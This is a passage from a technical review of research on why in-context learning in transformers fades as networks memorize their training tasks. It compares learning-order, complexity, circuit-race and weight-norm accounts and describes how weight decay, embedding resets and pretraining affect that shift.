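If the higher-degree parts depend on statistical accidents in the training tasks, removing those accidents should delay memorization, even with very few tasks. Turnbull and Simon trained a random-feature network on only four three-dimensional tasks, chosen to have a mean of zero and equal spread in every direction, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The network generalized almost perfectly and had not begun to memorize after nearly a billion contexts. This was a single run with long contexts of 96 examples. In theory, the network would still memorize eventually.

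The more important test used transformers, which can learn features and form circuits. These were 12-layer networks in the style of GPT-2, trained for 300,000 steps with Adam and no weight decay. Every network had 256 training tasks with $d = 8$ and $L = 16$, and every set of tasks had the same mean and covariance. The sets differed in their higher-order statistics:

| Training tasks | Third-order statistics | Fourth-order statistics | Result |
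|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random draws | As they fell by chance | As they fell by chance | Generalized, then memorized |
| Symmetric, reduced kurtosis | None | 30% of the starting level | Generalized for longer before memorizing |
| Symmetric, no kurtosis | None | Almost none | Still generalizing at the end |

In a symmetric set, every task $\beta$ has a partner $-\beta$, which cancels the skewness. The pairing also leaves only 128 independent tasks to store, so symmetric and ordinary sets differ in more than skewness. Comparing the two symmetric sets is cleaner because they have the same number of tasks and the same symmetry but differ in kurtosis.

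Storage alone can't easily explain this difference. By a simple count, the two sets require the same amount of memorization, yet only one network started memorizing within the run. Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization depends on how closely the training tasks resemble a Gaussian distribution, and that having many tasks helps because chance deviations from it average out. Each deviation shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of tasks.

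The networks memorized later when the first useful memorizing term was weaker or missing, which supports the learning-order view. The result doesn't show that the transformers lacked circuits, because a memorizing circuit might also form more slowly when the training tasks have fewer distinctive statistics to exploit.

### Fit against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reaches a similar view without deriving the order of learning. It assumes networks are biased towards simple solutions and examines how quickly evidence from the training data should overcome that bias. It covers three tasks: in-context linear regression, a classification task with item-label pairs, and "balls and urns", in which the network sees balls of several types drawn from one of $T$ urns and predicts the type of the next ball.

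In all three, the transformers' outputs moved between a memorizing predictor, which considers only the training tasks, and a generalizing one, which considers every task the generator could have drawn. The paper models the network's output as a weighted average of the two. Let $\eta$ be the logarithm of the odds on the memorizing predictor, so that its weight in the average is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. After $N$ training steps with $T$ tasks,

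$$\eta(N,T)=\gamma N^{1-a}\,\Delta\ell(T)-\Delta c(T)$$

The first term is the evidence from the data. $\Delta\ell$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training distribution. The exponent $a$ reflects the diminishing returns of training, and $\gamma$ sets how fast evidence builds up. The second term is the extra cost of the memorizing predictor's complexity:

$$\Delta c(T) = \log 2\,\left(K_M(T)^{b} - K_G(T)^{b}\right)$$

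$K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, and $b$ adjusts for how hard complex solutions are for a transformer to implement. A predictor's complexity is, in principle, the length of the shortest program that implements it. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so the study estimates it by compressing each predictor's code and data with several standard compressors and taking the size of the smallest file. The memorizing predictor must include every training task, so its file grows with $T$.

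Suppose $a = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$, $\Delta\ell = 0.1$ and $\Delta c = 10$. After 2,500 steps $\eta$ is $-5$, and the memorizing predictor has a weight of under 1%. After 10,000 steps the two predictors have equal weight, and after 22,500 steps the memorizing one has over 99%. The crossover comes at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta c(T)}{\gamma\,\Delta\ell(T)}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-a}}$$

If training on more tasks doubled the complexity penalty, the crossover would move from 10,000 to 40,000 steps. If it also halved the loss advantage, the crossover would move to 160,000 steps.

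This is why transience appears at moderate task diversity. When there are few tasks, memorizing them is easy and takes over almost at once, so the model generalizes little beforehand. With many tasks, the crossover may lie far beyond the end of training. In the balls-and-urns experiments, the time to transience grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks, as the formula predicts, though the last two measured points deviated from the predicted curve.

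The formula fits the transformers' outputs closely. Its only free parameters are $a$, $b$ and $\gamma$, which the study fitted to part of the results from 11 training runs and then used to predict the rest. The mean $R^2$ across different network widths, context lengths and task sizes was 0.97 for linear regression, and the fit was about as good on the other two tasks.

However, a good fit doesn't establish the cause, because the model assumes the bias towards simplicity. The study lists as a limitation that it assumes a simple link between program length and complexity for a transformer. For instance, wider networks memorized more readily, and the model accounts for this with a smaller fitted value of $b$, even though the predictors are no simpler.

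Turnbull and Simon's results with symmetric task sets are hard to explain with this measure. Sets with the same number of tasks should compress to about the same size, yet they led to memorization at different times. The formula could still fit if removing the kurtosis made memorizing less useful on the training tasks, but Turnbull and Simon think the memorizing predictors differ too little to explain the timing.

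### Circuits that learn at different speeds

The general solution may also come first because its circuit forms faster. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) studies a network with one attention layer followed by an MLP. Each item is a random vector with one of two labels. The context holds 100 item-label pairs, one of which matches the query. The network learned to use the context only when the training data had more than about 10,000 different pairs. With fewer, it memorized the labels.

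A natural guess is that the network runs out of room to memorize. Nguyen and Reddy rule this out for their network, because its MLP could eventually memorize 50,000 pairs when they trained it separately. They explain the threshold by speed instead. In their simplified model, the MLP recalls the label from the query alone, the attention layer copies it from the context, and the network adds the two logits. Two numbers describe the copying circuit: $s$, how sharply attention picks out the matching item, and $w$, how strongly the copied label counts. Near the start of training they change as

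$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{q}{L}\left(e^{s} - q_2 w\right),\qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = \frac{q}{L}\,w\,e^{s}$$

where $L$ is again the context length, $q$ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label, and $q_2$ is a number between 0 and 1. At first $q$ is about one half. As the MLP memorizes, $q$ shrinks and the copying circuit learns more and more slowly. If the MLP finishes first, copying never forms. The circuits share no parts, but each reduces the errors from which the other could learn.

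The time to memorize grew roughly as the number of pairs to the power 0.7, so ten times as many pairs took about five times as long. Nguyen and Reddy call this a memorization scaling law. The time to learn copying grows in proportion to the context length and doesn't depend on the number of pairs. The threshold number of pairs should therefore grow as the context length to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The measured exponent in the original network was 1.41. Near the threshold, identical set-ups with different random seeds either learned copying fairly early or never learned it, as one would expect from a race between memorization and copying.

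Transience needs something further in this model. Once copying works, memorization slows dramatically because few errors remain, but it continues. Without a penalty on $w$, copying keeps getting stronger and in-context learning lasts. With an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$ on $w$ alone, the loss becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{L} \approx m\,e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

where $m$ measures how much the MLP still has to memorize. The minimum is where $w e^{w} = m/\lambda$. If $\lambda = 0.001$, copying settles at a strength of about 5.2 when $m = 1$. It falls to 0.57 when $m = 0.001$ and to about 0.01 when $m = 0.00001$. As memorization progresses, the benefit of copying no longer outweighs the penalty on it.

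In the full one-layer network, too, Nguyen and Reddy saw transience only when they regularized the attention layer more strongly than the MLP. The race they describe explains why in-context learning comes first, but not why it fades in the Omniglot baseline, which had no regularization penalty.

### Two thresholds for Markov chains

Memorizing can also fit the training data better. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. The network can generalize by using an induction head to count which states have followed the current one in the context, or it can memorize by working out which training chain produced the sequence and recalling that chain's transition probabilities. Memorizing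 predicts well from a shorter sequence, so it reaches a lower training loss.

The outcome depended on the number of chains. With fewer than about 94, the networks briefly tracked only how common each state was, then went straight to memorizing. With more than 94, they formed an induction head and generalized, but many switched to memorizing with further training. Gibson and colleagues estimate that beyond about 7,000 chains, generalization would last indefinitely.

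They attribute the lower threshold to a race like Nguyen and Reddy's, and they tested this by changing how fast the network learned each circuit. When they slowed learning in the part of the attention layer that the induction head needs, the threshold roughly doubled. The slowdown didn't change what the network could represent, so capacity can't explain the doubling. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold.

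Capacity seems to set the upper threshold. The memorizing circuit compresses the sequence into a vector that identifies the chain, and a later MLP turns this vector into predictions. In a reduced version of the circuit, removing one hidden layer from that MLP made memorizing lose its advantage at a tenth as many chains.

Between the two thresholds, generalization lasted longer with more chains. Its duration was approximately proportional to $(7{,}000 - \text{number of chains})^{-2}$. By this power law, generalization would last four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000.

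The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, because training loss was still declining when the runs with many chains ended. A second estimate, based on the share of chains memorized, is about 5,000. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* has no comparable capacity limit, so in its formula memorization eventually takes over as long as it lowers the training loss at all. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether transience with very many tasks happens slowly or not at all, and the published runs are too short to show which is right.

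### Complexity is not weight norm

The complexity account looks similar to Varma and colleagues' efficiency view. In both, memorizing costs more as the number of tasks grows, while the cost of the general solution stays about the same. But they measure cost differently, and the cost enters at a different point:

| | Complexity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| What grows with more tasks | Compressed length of the memorizing predictor | Weight norm needed to memorize at a given logit |
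| When it matters | As a starting bias, which evidence can outweigh | At every step while weight decay is on |
| Effect of longer training | A better-fitting solution eventually wins | The balance between loss and norm remains |

The last row follows from the formulas. In the complexity account, evidence for the better-fitting solution keeps accumulating while the complexity penalty stays fixed, so a large penalty only delays memorization. Under weight decay, each step minimizes the loss and the weight penalty together. If memorizing adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, further training doesn't change that.

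A solution that can be written as a short program need not have a small weight norm or be quick to learn. A program for addition modulo 113 is far shorter than a list of the roughly 3,830 equations on which Nanda and colleagues trained their network, yet the network memorized the equations first. If training always found the shorter program first, there would be no grokking on this task. The complexity account could therefore be right about in-context regression and still not explain why the order is reversed in modular arithmetic. To explain the reversal, it would need a measure of what is simple for the network itself, which might rank memorizing a small table as easier than building a circuit for rotation.

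Conversely, the efficiency view predicts which solution should remain at the end of training under weight decay, but it has to assume that the other solution is learned faster. The race models explain that order by learning speeds that researchers can measure and change.

### When both strategies solve the task

These accounts work best when memorizing has a clear advantage on the training data. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues explain where that advantage comes from, using a model in which a gate learns to choose, for each input, whichever of an in-weights and an in-context predictor has the lower expected error. The in-weights predictor's excess error on an item falls roughly as $\log(n)/n$, where $n$ is the number of times that item has been the query. The in-context predictor averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to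 items similar to the query, so any wrong label in the context leaves some error that more data can't remove.

In-context learning should therefore fade first for common items and last for rare ones. In small transformers trained on a task with five common and five rare classes, where the context contained the query's class 90% of the time, in-context learning did fade first for the common classes as the training set grew. At intermediate sizes, the networks used both strategies. Doubling the noise in the inputs kept in-context learning from fading, because the in-weights predictor could no longer do well. With 95 rare classes instead of five, in-context learning lasted to larger training sets. These experiments compare separate networks trained on different amounts of data for the same number of steps, so they show the effect of more data more directly than the effect of longer training.

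Chan, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where certain people live. They then told it in the prompt that one of them lived somewhere else. The original model always answered from the prompt, but the fine-tuned one sometimes gave the memorized city. This shows that memorization can override in-context answers in a real language model. However, the change required new training data, so it is closer to ungrokking than to a loss of in-context learning during a single run on unchanged data.

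The theory leaves open the case of Singh and colleagues' Omniglot task, where both strategies can in principle answer every training sequence perfectly. If neither has an advantage, nothing drives the gate to switch. The same holds in the other accounts. The crossover time in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* goes to infinity as the difference in loss approaches zero, and copying in Nguyen and Reddy's model lasts unless a penalty weakens it.

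In-context learning nevertheless faded in the Omniglot baseline. The learning-order view can accommodate this if stored labels still gave a slightly lower loss after accuracy was perfect, which fits the finding that copying lasted when the matching drawings were identical. But in some of Chan, Chen and colleagues' experiments where both strategies could in principle do equally well, in-context learning persisted or existed alongside in-weights learning. They suggest that the outcome in such cases depends on how well in-context learning performs after a finite amount of training, which is much harder to analyse than its eventual error.

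## What weight decay does to in-context learning

On the Omniglot task, a small difference between in-context and in-weights learning may determine which one lasts, and weight decay can change the outcome.

### The L2 sweep

Singh and colleagues added the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training loss. The penalty covered the whole network, apart from the parameters of the batch normalization layers, which rescale activations. Because they trained with Adam, this was L2 regularization and not the decoupled decay of AdamW. They compared runs with increasingly large coefficients:

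| L2 coefficient | Accuracy on the in-context test | Accuracy on the in-weights test |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Rises, then fades | Rises very slowly |
| Increasing, up to 0.0001 | The decline flattens until it disappears | At some strengths, rises slightly and then falls |
| Above 0.0001 | Rises, then fades again | Never rises above zero |

In the middle range, in-context learning lasts and in-weights learning fades, the reverse of the usual order. Singh and colleagues claim this only for the length of their runs. The total loss, including the penalty, levelled off in these runs.

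Singh and colleagues describe the networks trained with weight decay above 0.0001 as over-regularized. Copying disappears in these networks, but recall doesn't replace it. The weights may be too small to support either strategy, or the networks may have switched to CIWL, the hybrid that picks whichever label in the context the weights associate with the query. The in-weights test can't distinguish these possibilities, because a network that uses CIWL also fails it.

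### Does copying need less weight?

Singh and colleagues conclude from the sweep that the in-context circuit has a lower norm than the in-weights one. They infer this from which ability survived and don't report the norm of either circuit.

The inference can be made explicit. Let $\ell_C$ and $\ell_S$ be the training losses with copying and with stored labels, and $N_C$ and $N_S$ the squared norms. With an L2 coefficient of $\lambda$, copying has the lower total if

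$$\ell_C + \lambda N_C < \ell_S + \lambda N_S$$

Networks without a penalty abandon copying, which suggests that $\ell_S$ is lower than $\ell_C$. Copying can then win under a penalty only if $N_C$ is lower than $N_S$, and it does so above the coefficient

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\ell_C - \ell_S}{N_S - N_C}$$

For example, if stored labels lower the loss by 0.0004 but raise the squared norm from 60 to 100, the threshold is 0.00001.

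This argument assumes that training reaches the solution with the lowest total. The penalty might instead slow memorization so much that it needs more than 50 million steps. In that case, the persistence of copying would be weak evidence about its norm.

It also assumes that the network ends with one circuit or the other, but both may partly survive. The ordinary in-context test would not show which one dominates. The flipped test would show this, but Singh and colleagues used it on a different set of networks.

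Researchers could measure circuit efficiency directly by training networks that each have only one kind of circuit, as Varma and colleagues did, and comparing their norms at the same logit. The studies of competition already provide suitable sequences, which only copying, only recall or only CIWL can solve. Comparing copying with CIWL matters most if CIWL is what usually replaces copying.

### Decay on one part of the network

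Singh and colleagues also applied weight decay to one type of layer at a time:

| Layers with weight decay | In-context learning |
|---|---|
| Self-attention only | Still fades |
| MLPs only | Fades less |
| Image network only | Fades less |

Earlier evidence suggests that MLP layers store factual associations. If so, weight decay on those layers makes it harder to store the labels, which removes the strategy that competes with copying them from the context.

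The image network needs a slightly different explanation because it turns drawings into vectors. With large weights, it may learn to separate the 1,600 characters so well that the rest of the network can easily attach a label to each. Weight decay would limit this separation. The study of dual representation spaces suggested a similar reason why a larger image network can harm in-context learning.

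Nguyen and Reddy found a matching effect. They trained their one-layer network with plain stochastic gradient descent and a negligible weight decay of $10^{-10}$, then varied the decay on the attention layer. Stronger decay made accuracy on the in-context test fall back to 90% earlier in training, after it had reached 99%. With very weak decay, in-context learning didn't fade within the run, and with very strong decay, the network never learned to copy.

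This fits their simplified model, in which a network with a penalty coefficient one-tenth as large has to memorize ten times more thoroughly before it stops copying.

The two studies agree that applying weight decay to attention does not protect copying, and that the effect of weight decay depends on where it is applied. But without any weight decay, Nguyen and Reddy's network retains the ability to copy, while the Omniglot networks lose it.

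A penalty on the whole network affects both circuits. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that its effects on the two are hard to separate, and that this may explain the puzzling results of the L2 sweep. For instance, a moderate penalty might mainly hinder the circuit that stores labels, while a penalty above 0.0001 might also suppress copying. That would fit the return of transience at the top of the sweep, but nobody has tested it by varying the penalty on each circuit independently.

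### Three readings of the protective effect

According to the efficiency view, weight decay favours copying because copying needs a smaller weight norm to produce the same logit. Another explanation is that weight decay happens to have its largest effect on the layers that store associations. If so, the total norm of each circuit matters less than which layers contain its weights.

The third reading comes from the learning-order view, in which the general solution is an early, simple stage of the memorizing one. Weight decay may keep the network from completing the later stages. Kernel regression offers a way to make this precise, because its formula already includes a penalty. Turnbull and Simon write the prediction for a new context $z$ as

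$$\hat f(z) = K_{zZ}\left(K_{ZZ}+\delta I\right)^{-1}y$$

where $K_{ZZ}$ holds the similarities between training contexts, $K_{zZ}$ the similarities between $z$ and each of them, and $y$ the training answers. The number $\delta$ is the ridge parameter, and a larger value penalizes complicated functions more.

The effect of raising $\delta$ is an inference from this formula. The target splits into components, each with an eigenvalue $\mu_i$ that sets how readily the kernel learns it. With a large number $n$ of training contexts, the machine learns roughly this fraction of component $i$:

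$$\frac{n\mu_i}{n\mu_i+\delta}$$

Suppose $n$ is a million, and the eigenvalues are $10^{-3}$ for the degree-three part, which generalizes, and $10^{-6}$ for the degree-five part, which begins to memorize.

| Ridge parameter $\delta$ | Share of the degree-three part learned | Share of the degree-five part learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 100 | 91% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 0.01% |

A ridge parameter of 100 removes most of the memorization while leaving the general solution nearly intact. A much larger one removes both.

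Whether this protection lasts depends on how the penalty scales with the data. If $\delta$ stays at 100 while the number of contexts grows to 100 million, the shares return to 99.9% and 50%, so the ridge has only delayed memorization. But neural network training usually minimizes the average loss plus a penalty. In kernel regression this corresponds to a ridge that grows with the data, $\delta = n\lambda$, and the fraction becomes $\mu_i/(\mu_i+\lambda)$. More data then doesn't change the fraction, and parts with eigenvalues well below $\lambda$ stay almost entirely unlearned.

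The three readings make different predictions:

| Reading | Strength of decay | Location of decay | Number of tasks or classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay favours the circuit that needs less weight | Affects the speed of the change but not the end state | Only weights in the penalized layers count towards a circuit's cost | With few classes, decay should speed the loss of copying |
| Decay hinders storage | More decay on the storage layers gives more protection | Decisive | Decay should protect copying even with few classes, though less strongly |
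| Decay blocks the complex part of the solution | Each strength sets a cut-off for what the network can learn | No particular layer is special | With more tasks, weaker decay should be enough |

Turnbull and Simon found that the memorizing terms depend on chance irregularities among the tasks, which average out as the number of tasks grows. The last prediction for the third reading follows from this finding.

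The experiments with decay on one type of layer fit the second reading most naturally, but they don't rule out the first. If only the MLPs are decayed, a copying circuit in the attention layers adds almost nothing to the penalty, and the same is true of labels stored in the MLPs if only attention is decayed. The efficiency view therefore predicts the same results once it counts only the penalized weights. The kernel calculation has no layers, so the third reading needs some further assumption to explain these results.

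Varying the number of classes would separate the first two readings better. The sweep used the standard 1,600, where both predict protection. With far fewer classes, only the storage view still predicts it. But in-context learning may not emerge with few classes, so the test would need enough classes for copying to appear but few enough that storing their labels takes little weight norm.

The two-layer network from the coopetition study would provide another test. It has no MLPs, and its switch to CIWL happens in the embedding and first attention layer. Weight decay on all attention layers would affect both strategies, so the simple rule that attention layers copy information and MLPs store it could not predict the result.

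### Why would the strength of decay matter?

Varma and colleagues' theorem predicts the same end state at every strength of weight decay, and their ungrokking experiments largely agreed. In the L2 sweep, however, the decline becomes flatter as the coefficient rises.

The simplest reply is that the runs were too short. Weak decay may need more than 50 million steps to take full effect, so the sweep may show networks approaching the same end state at different speeds. But in-context learning still fades within the run under weak decay. If the end state always favours copying, this reply oddly implies that those networks should later regain in-context learning. Singh and colleagues report no such second rise, though longer runs might reveal one.

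Adam also changes what the L2 coefficient does. When the training loss has almost no gradient for a weight, the penalty supplies nearly all of it. Adam divides this gradient by its own typical size, which cancels the coefficient, so the weight shrinks by about one learning rate per step whether the coefficient is 0.00001 or 0.0001. A larger coefficient mainly increases the number of weights for which the penalty outweighs the loss. A graded effect is therefore less surprising under Adam with L2 than under AdamW, where the coefficient directly sets the speed of shrinking. But Adam's rescaling affects only the path of training, because the combined gradient is zero at the same solutions as under plain gradient descent.

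A more promising reply drops the theorem's assumption that relative efficiency is fixed, meaning that the ratio of the two circuits' norms is the same at every logit size. This may not hold for copying, because its matching is imperfect. In the earlier example, attention gives copying a margin of 0.8 times its strength on nine sequences in ten and only 0.2 times on the tenth, while recall's margin equals its strength on all of them. Suppose also that copying needs half as much norm as recall for each unit of strength.

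| Average training loss | Strength recall needs | Strength copying needs | Copying's norm relative to recall's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 0.75 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 23 | 1.7 |
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 46 | 2.0 |

Copying is more efficient than storing labels when the loss is moderate, but not when it is very low, because the last improvements all have to come from the poorly matched sequences. Strong weight decay keeps the loss from falling below a moderate level, which favours copying, while weak decay lets it fall further, which favours stored labels.

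The example assumes the factor of one half and holds attention fixed, though a real network could sharpen its attention. It fits the lower part of the sweep but doesn't explain why copying fades again at weight decay above 0.0001, where copying should have the greatest advantage. Adopting this reply also means giving up the prediction that the strength of weight decay doesn't affect the end state.

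### The puzzle of training without decay

The runs without weight decay pose a second problem for the efficiency view. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with a large margin relative to their norm, which should favour copying in these runs, yet copying still disappears.

Efficiency that changes with logit size could resolve this. Without decay, the logits keep growing, so training moves towards the bottom row of the table, where copying is at a disadvantage. The margin in this theory is the smallest one on any training example, so a few badly matched sequences can make copying a poor solution by this standard even if it works well on the rest. In that case, the tendency that was supposed to protect copying would help to remove it.

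This account fits the finding that in-context learning persisted when the matching drawings were identical, since no sequence is badly matched in that case. A proper test would require measuring the smallest margin that each circuit achieves at a given norm.

Another possible reply is that Adam has a different implicit bias from gradient descent. Adam gives most weights updates of similar size, whatever the size of their gradients, so it might favour solutions that don't need any large weights, even if they use many weights. For example, 10,000 weights of 0.01 and four weights of 0.5 both have a norm of 1, but each weight in the second set is 50 times as large. If label storage is spread over many small weights, Adam could favour it despite its higher norm.

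Nguyen and Reddy used stochastic gradient descent, and their network kept copying unless they penalized attention. This may support the reply, but their context also contained an exact copy of the query item, and exact copies preserve in-context learning under Adam too. The optimizer may therefore not be responsible. Training the standard Omniglot network with plain gradient descent would separate these two explanations.

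The best-known grokking run is a reason not to rely too much on Adam's preference. That run also used Adam without weight decay, but Adam led to the general solution there and leads away from it on Omniglot. Any explanation based on the optimizer has to account for this difference.

The third reply is that the implicit tendency is too slow to matter. Lyu and colleagues' network needed an enormous sum of learning rates to grok without weight decay. In the Omniglot runs, the learning rate rose to 0.0003 over the first 4,000 steps and then fell with the square root of the step number, so the rates sum to only about 270 over 50 million steps. The two totals aren't strictly comparable, because the networks and optimizers differ, but they suggest that the baseline runs are far from the stage at which the theory applies. If so, the puzzle disappears, but the theory no longer explains the baseline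 either, and a difference in fit and competition for shared parts would have to explain it instead.

### Forgetting the embeddings instead of shrinking the weights

Weight decay shrinks stored associations a little at every step. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested the more drastic method of erasing them. They studied its effect on a stricter form of in-context learning, which they call structural. A network has structural in-context learning if it can still do the task after someone replaces a token's embedding with a random vector, which prevents the network from relying on anything it has learned about that token.

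One experiment used a version of the task of eight pairs and a query, with 1,600 abstract tokens with trainable embeddings instead of drawings. A four-layer transformer learned to handle random tokens early in training, then abruptly lost that ability. It could still learn new labels for familiar tokens from the context, so one form of in-context learning can disappear while the other persists in the same run.

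To preserve the structural form, Anand and colleagues used active forgetting, a method from earlier work on multilingual models. They replaced all the token embeddings with new random ones, typically every 500 or 1,000 steps. Structural in-context learning then lasted, but the network could no longer memorize anything in its embeddings.

They next tried stopping the resets after a limited period, which they call temporary forgetting. In the eight-pair task, they reset the embeddings every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000 steps and then trained normally. The network learned to recall the labels of common tokens and kept its ability to handle new tokens.

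This fits the storage reading, since the resets act directly on a place where the network stores associations. But each reset also changes the task by giving the network unfamiliar vectors, and the benefit may come partly from training on such vectors. The lasting effect of temporary forgetting is also hard to explain if the end state depends only on the efficiency of the circuits. After the resets stop, the data and the loss are the same as in ordinary training, yet the network still behaves differently, at least over the length of these runs.

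Anand and colleagues trained a six-layer model on an artificial grammar task with very uneven token frequencies. Raising ordinary weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 barely changed the model's accuracy on rare and random tokens, whereas both kinds of forgetting raised that accuracy from near zero to near perfect.

This comparison provides limited evidence about end states because even the stronger weight decay acts slowly. The model used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00005, so a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks a weight by only 0.0005% per step. Over 60,000 steps, by which time all the models had nearly perfect validation accuracy, a weight with no other updates would lose about a quarter of its size. With a decay of 0.01, it would lose 3%. In a common grokking set-up, such a weight would halve in about 700 steps. The experiment shows that a tenfold increase from a low level doesn't help within a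 run of ordinary length, but much stronger decay might.

### Evidence from language-model pretraining

Anand and colleagues also looked for transience in real language models by testing saved versions from different points in pretraining. They first tested the MultiBERTs, repeated training runs of BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words. They trained a simple classifier to read a word's part of speech from the model's internal vectors, then applied it to sentences of the form "The dog is happy". When they replaced both the noun and the adjective with random vectors, the classifier could succeed only if the model had inferred their roles from the rest of the sentence. Its accuracy rose early in pretraining and then dropped to chance.

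In sentences with the words swapped, such as "The happy is dog", a word's position suggests one part of speech and the model's memory of the word suggests another. As pretraining went on, the model's vectors increasingly reflected each word's usual part of speech instead of its place in the sentence. The benefit of context also shrank sooner for common words than for rare ones, which matches the pattern in the small-scale experiments with skewed data.

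The second model was Pythia-1.4B, which predicts the next token, as most current language models do. Given that all X are Y and all Y are Z, it had to conclude that all X are Z. When the terms were letters, its accuracy kept improving until it was almost perfect. When an unseen token replaced X, its accuracy rose early in training but later fell below chance. The model could still reason from its context with letters, but had lost the ability to do so with a token it had never learned.

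Brief further training can repair this. Anand and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps. At each step they gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings, and afterwards restored the originals. Accuracy on the syllogism with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with ordinary letters fell only from 93.3% to 92.3%. Ordinary training on the same text left accuracy with unseen tokens well below chance.

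These results show that transience also occurs in language-model pretraining, though in a narrower form than on Omniglot. They don't show how weight decay affects it, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied weight decay during language-model pretraining and tracked in-context learning over time.

The nearest study, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* by Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), examines how well models adapt to further training. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters at different strengths of AdamW weight decay, then fine-tuned them on tasks such as mathematical and medical reasoning. Language models are commonly pretrained with a weight decay of 0.1, so they don't correspond to the Omniglot baseline, which was trained without a penalty.

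Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay than the default generally helped. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the best value for reasoning after fine-tuning was 1.0. With 140 tokens per parameter, it was 0.3, although 0.1 gave a lower pretraining loss. The setting with the lowest loss therefore isn't always the best for later use, which supports Singh and colleagues' warning about judging a model by its loss alone. But fine-tuning changes the weights, and a model that fine-tunes well may not be better at learning from examples in its input.

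Other work on pretraining reports a change in the opposite direction. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss became low and stayed low. For matched groups of training texts and benchmark questions, accuracy on the questions began to rise well after the model had memorized the texts. The delay was longer for texts the model memorized later.

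This resembles grokking more than transience, but the method would tend to miss an ability that appeared and later disappeared. Li and colleagues focused on benchmark questions that the model eventually answered correctly and kept answering correctly until the end of pretraining. They also fine-tuned each saved version of the model to follow instructions before testing it, which could restore an ability that pretraining had weakened.

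## Whether weight norm causes the switch in grokking

To explain how an L2 penalty affects in-context learning, the efficiency view borrows the idea from grokking that weight decay favours the solution with the smaller norm. This idea combines two claims. The timing claim is that a network generalizes once its norm has fallen far enough. The outcome claim is that training ends with the general rule because the rule needs a smaller weight norm than memorized answers do. Only the outcome claim could predict whether a transformer keeps copying labels from its context, but most experiments on norm in grokking test the timing claim.

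The idea that weight norm causes the switch goes back to *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which made networks grok by starting them from larger weights and concluded that generalizing solutions lie at a smaller norm. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) summarize the theory in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. Weight decay shrinks the norm exponentially until it reaches the region where networks generalize, so halving the decay should double the delay before generalization.

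### How long the norm takes to fall

An overlapping team, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, worked out how long this should take. Let $V$ be the squared weight norm, measured when the network has memorized its data ($V_{\text{mem}}$) and again after it has grokked ($V_{\text{post}}$). Up to a constant factor, the delay is

$$T_{\text{grok}}-T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$$

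where $\gamma$ is the fraction by which $V$ shrinks at each step. After memorization the training loss has almost no gradient, so weight decay shrinks the weights at a steady rate. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, the squared norm loses about 0.2% per step.

They tested the formula on one-layer transformers that learned modular addition from half of the addition table. For modulus 53, the squared norm fell from 5,366 to 188. The natural logarithm of the ratio between these values is 3.35, and dividing it by 0.002 predicts a delay of about 1,680 steps, compared with a measured 2,086. For modulus 127, the formula predicts about 1,000 steps, compared with a measured 585. The formula gets the trend right, with a correlation of 0.91 across 49 runs, but not the exact times. The fitted rate of shrinking was closer to 0.14% per step than to the 0.2% used here, which would make both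 predicted delays about 40% longer.

The team then varied the strength of decay on addition modulo 97, with ten runs at each setting:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean step of grokking | Squared norm at memorization | Squared norm later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 |
| 0.01 | 0 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
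| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5.0 | 0 | – | – | 232 |

In the middle range, the delay is close to inversely proportional to the weight decay. After subtracting the time to memorize, the delays at decay strengths of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 are roughly 12,100, 4,200, 2,100 and 1,000 steps. Multiplying each delay by its decay strength gives between 1,000 and 1,260. The total times rise only sixfold as decay falls from 1.0 to 0.1 because they include the time to memorize.

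The failures with weak weight decay provide little evidence, because those runs stopped at 15,000 steps. If networks with a decay of 0.01 had to reach the same final norm as those with 0.1, the formula would predict a delay of about 100,000 steps. In 15,000 steps, a decay of 0.01 alone would shrink a weight by only 14%.

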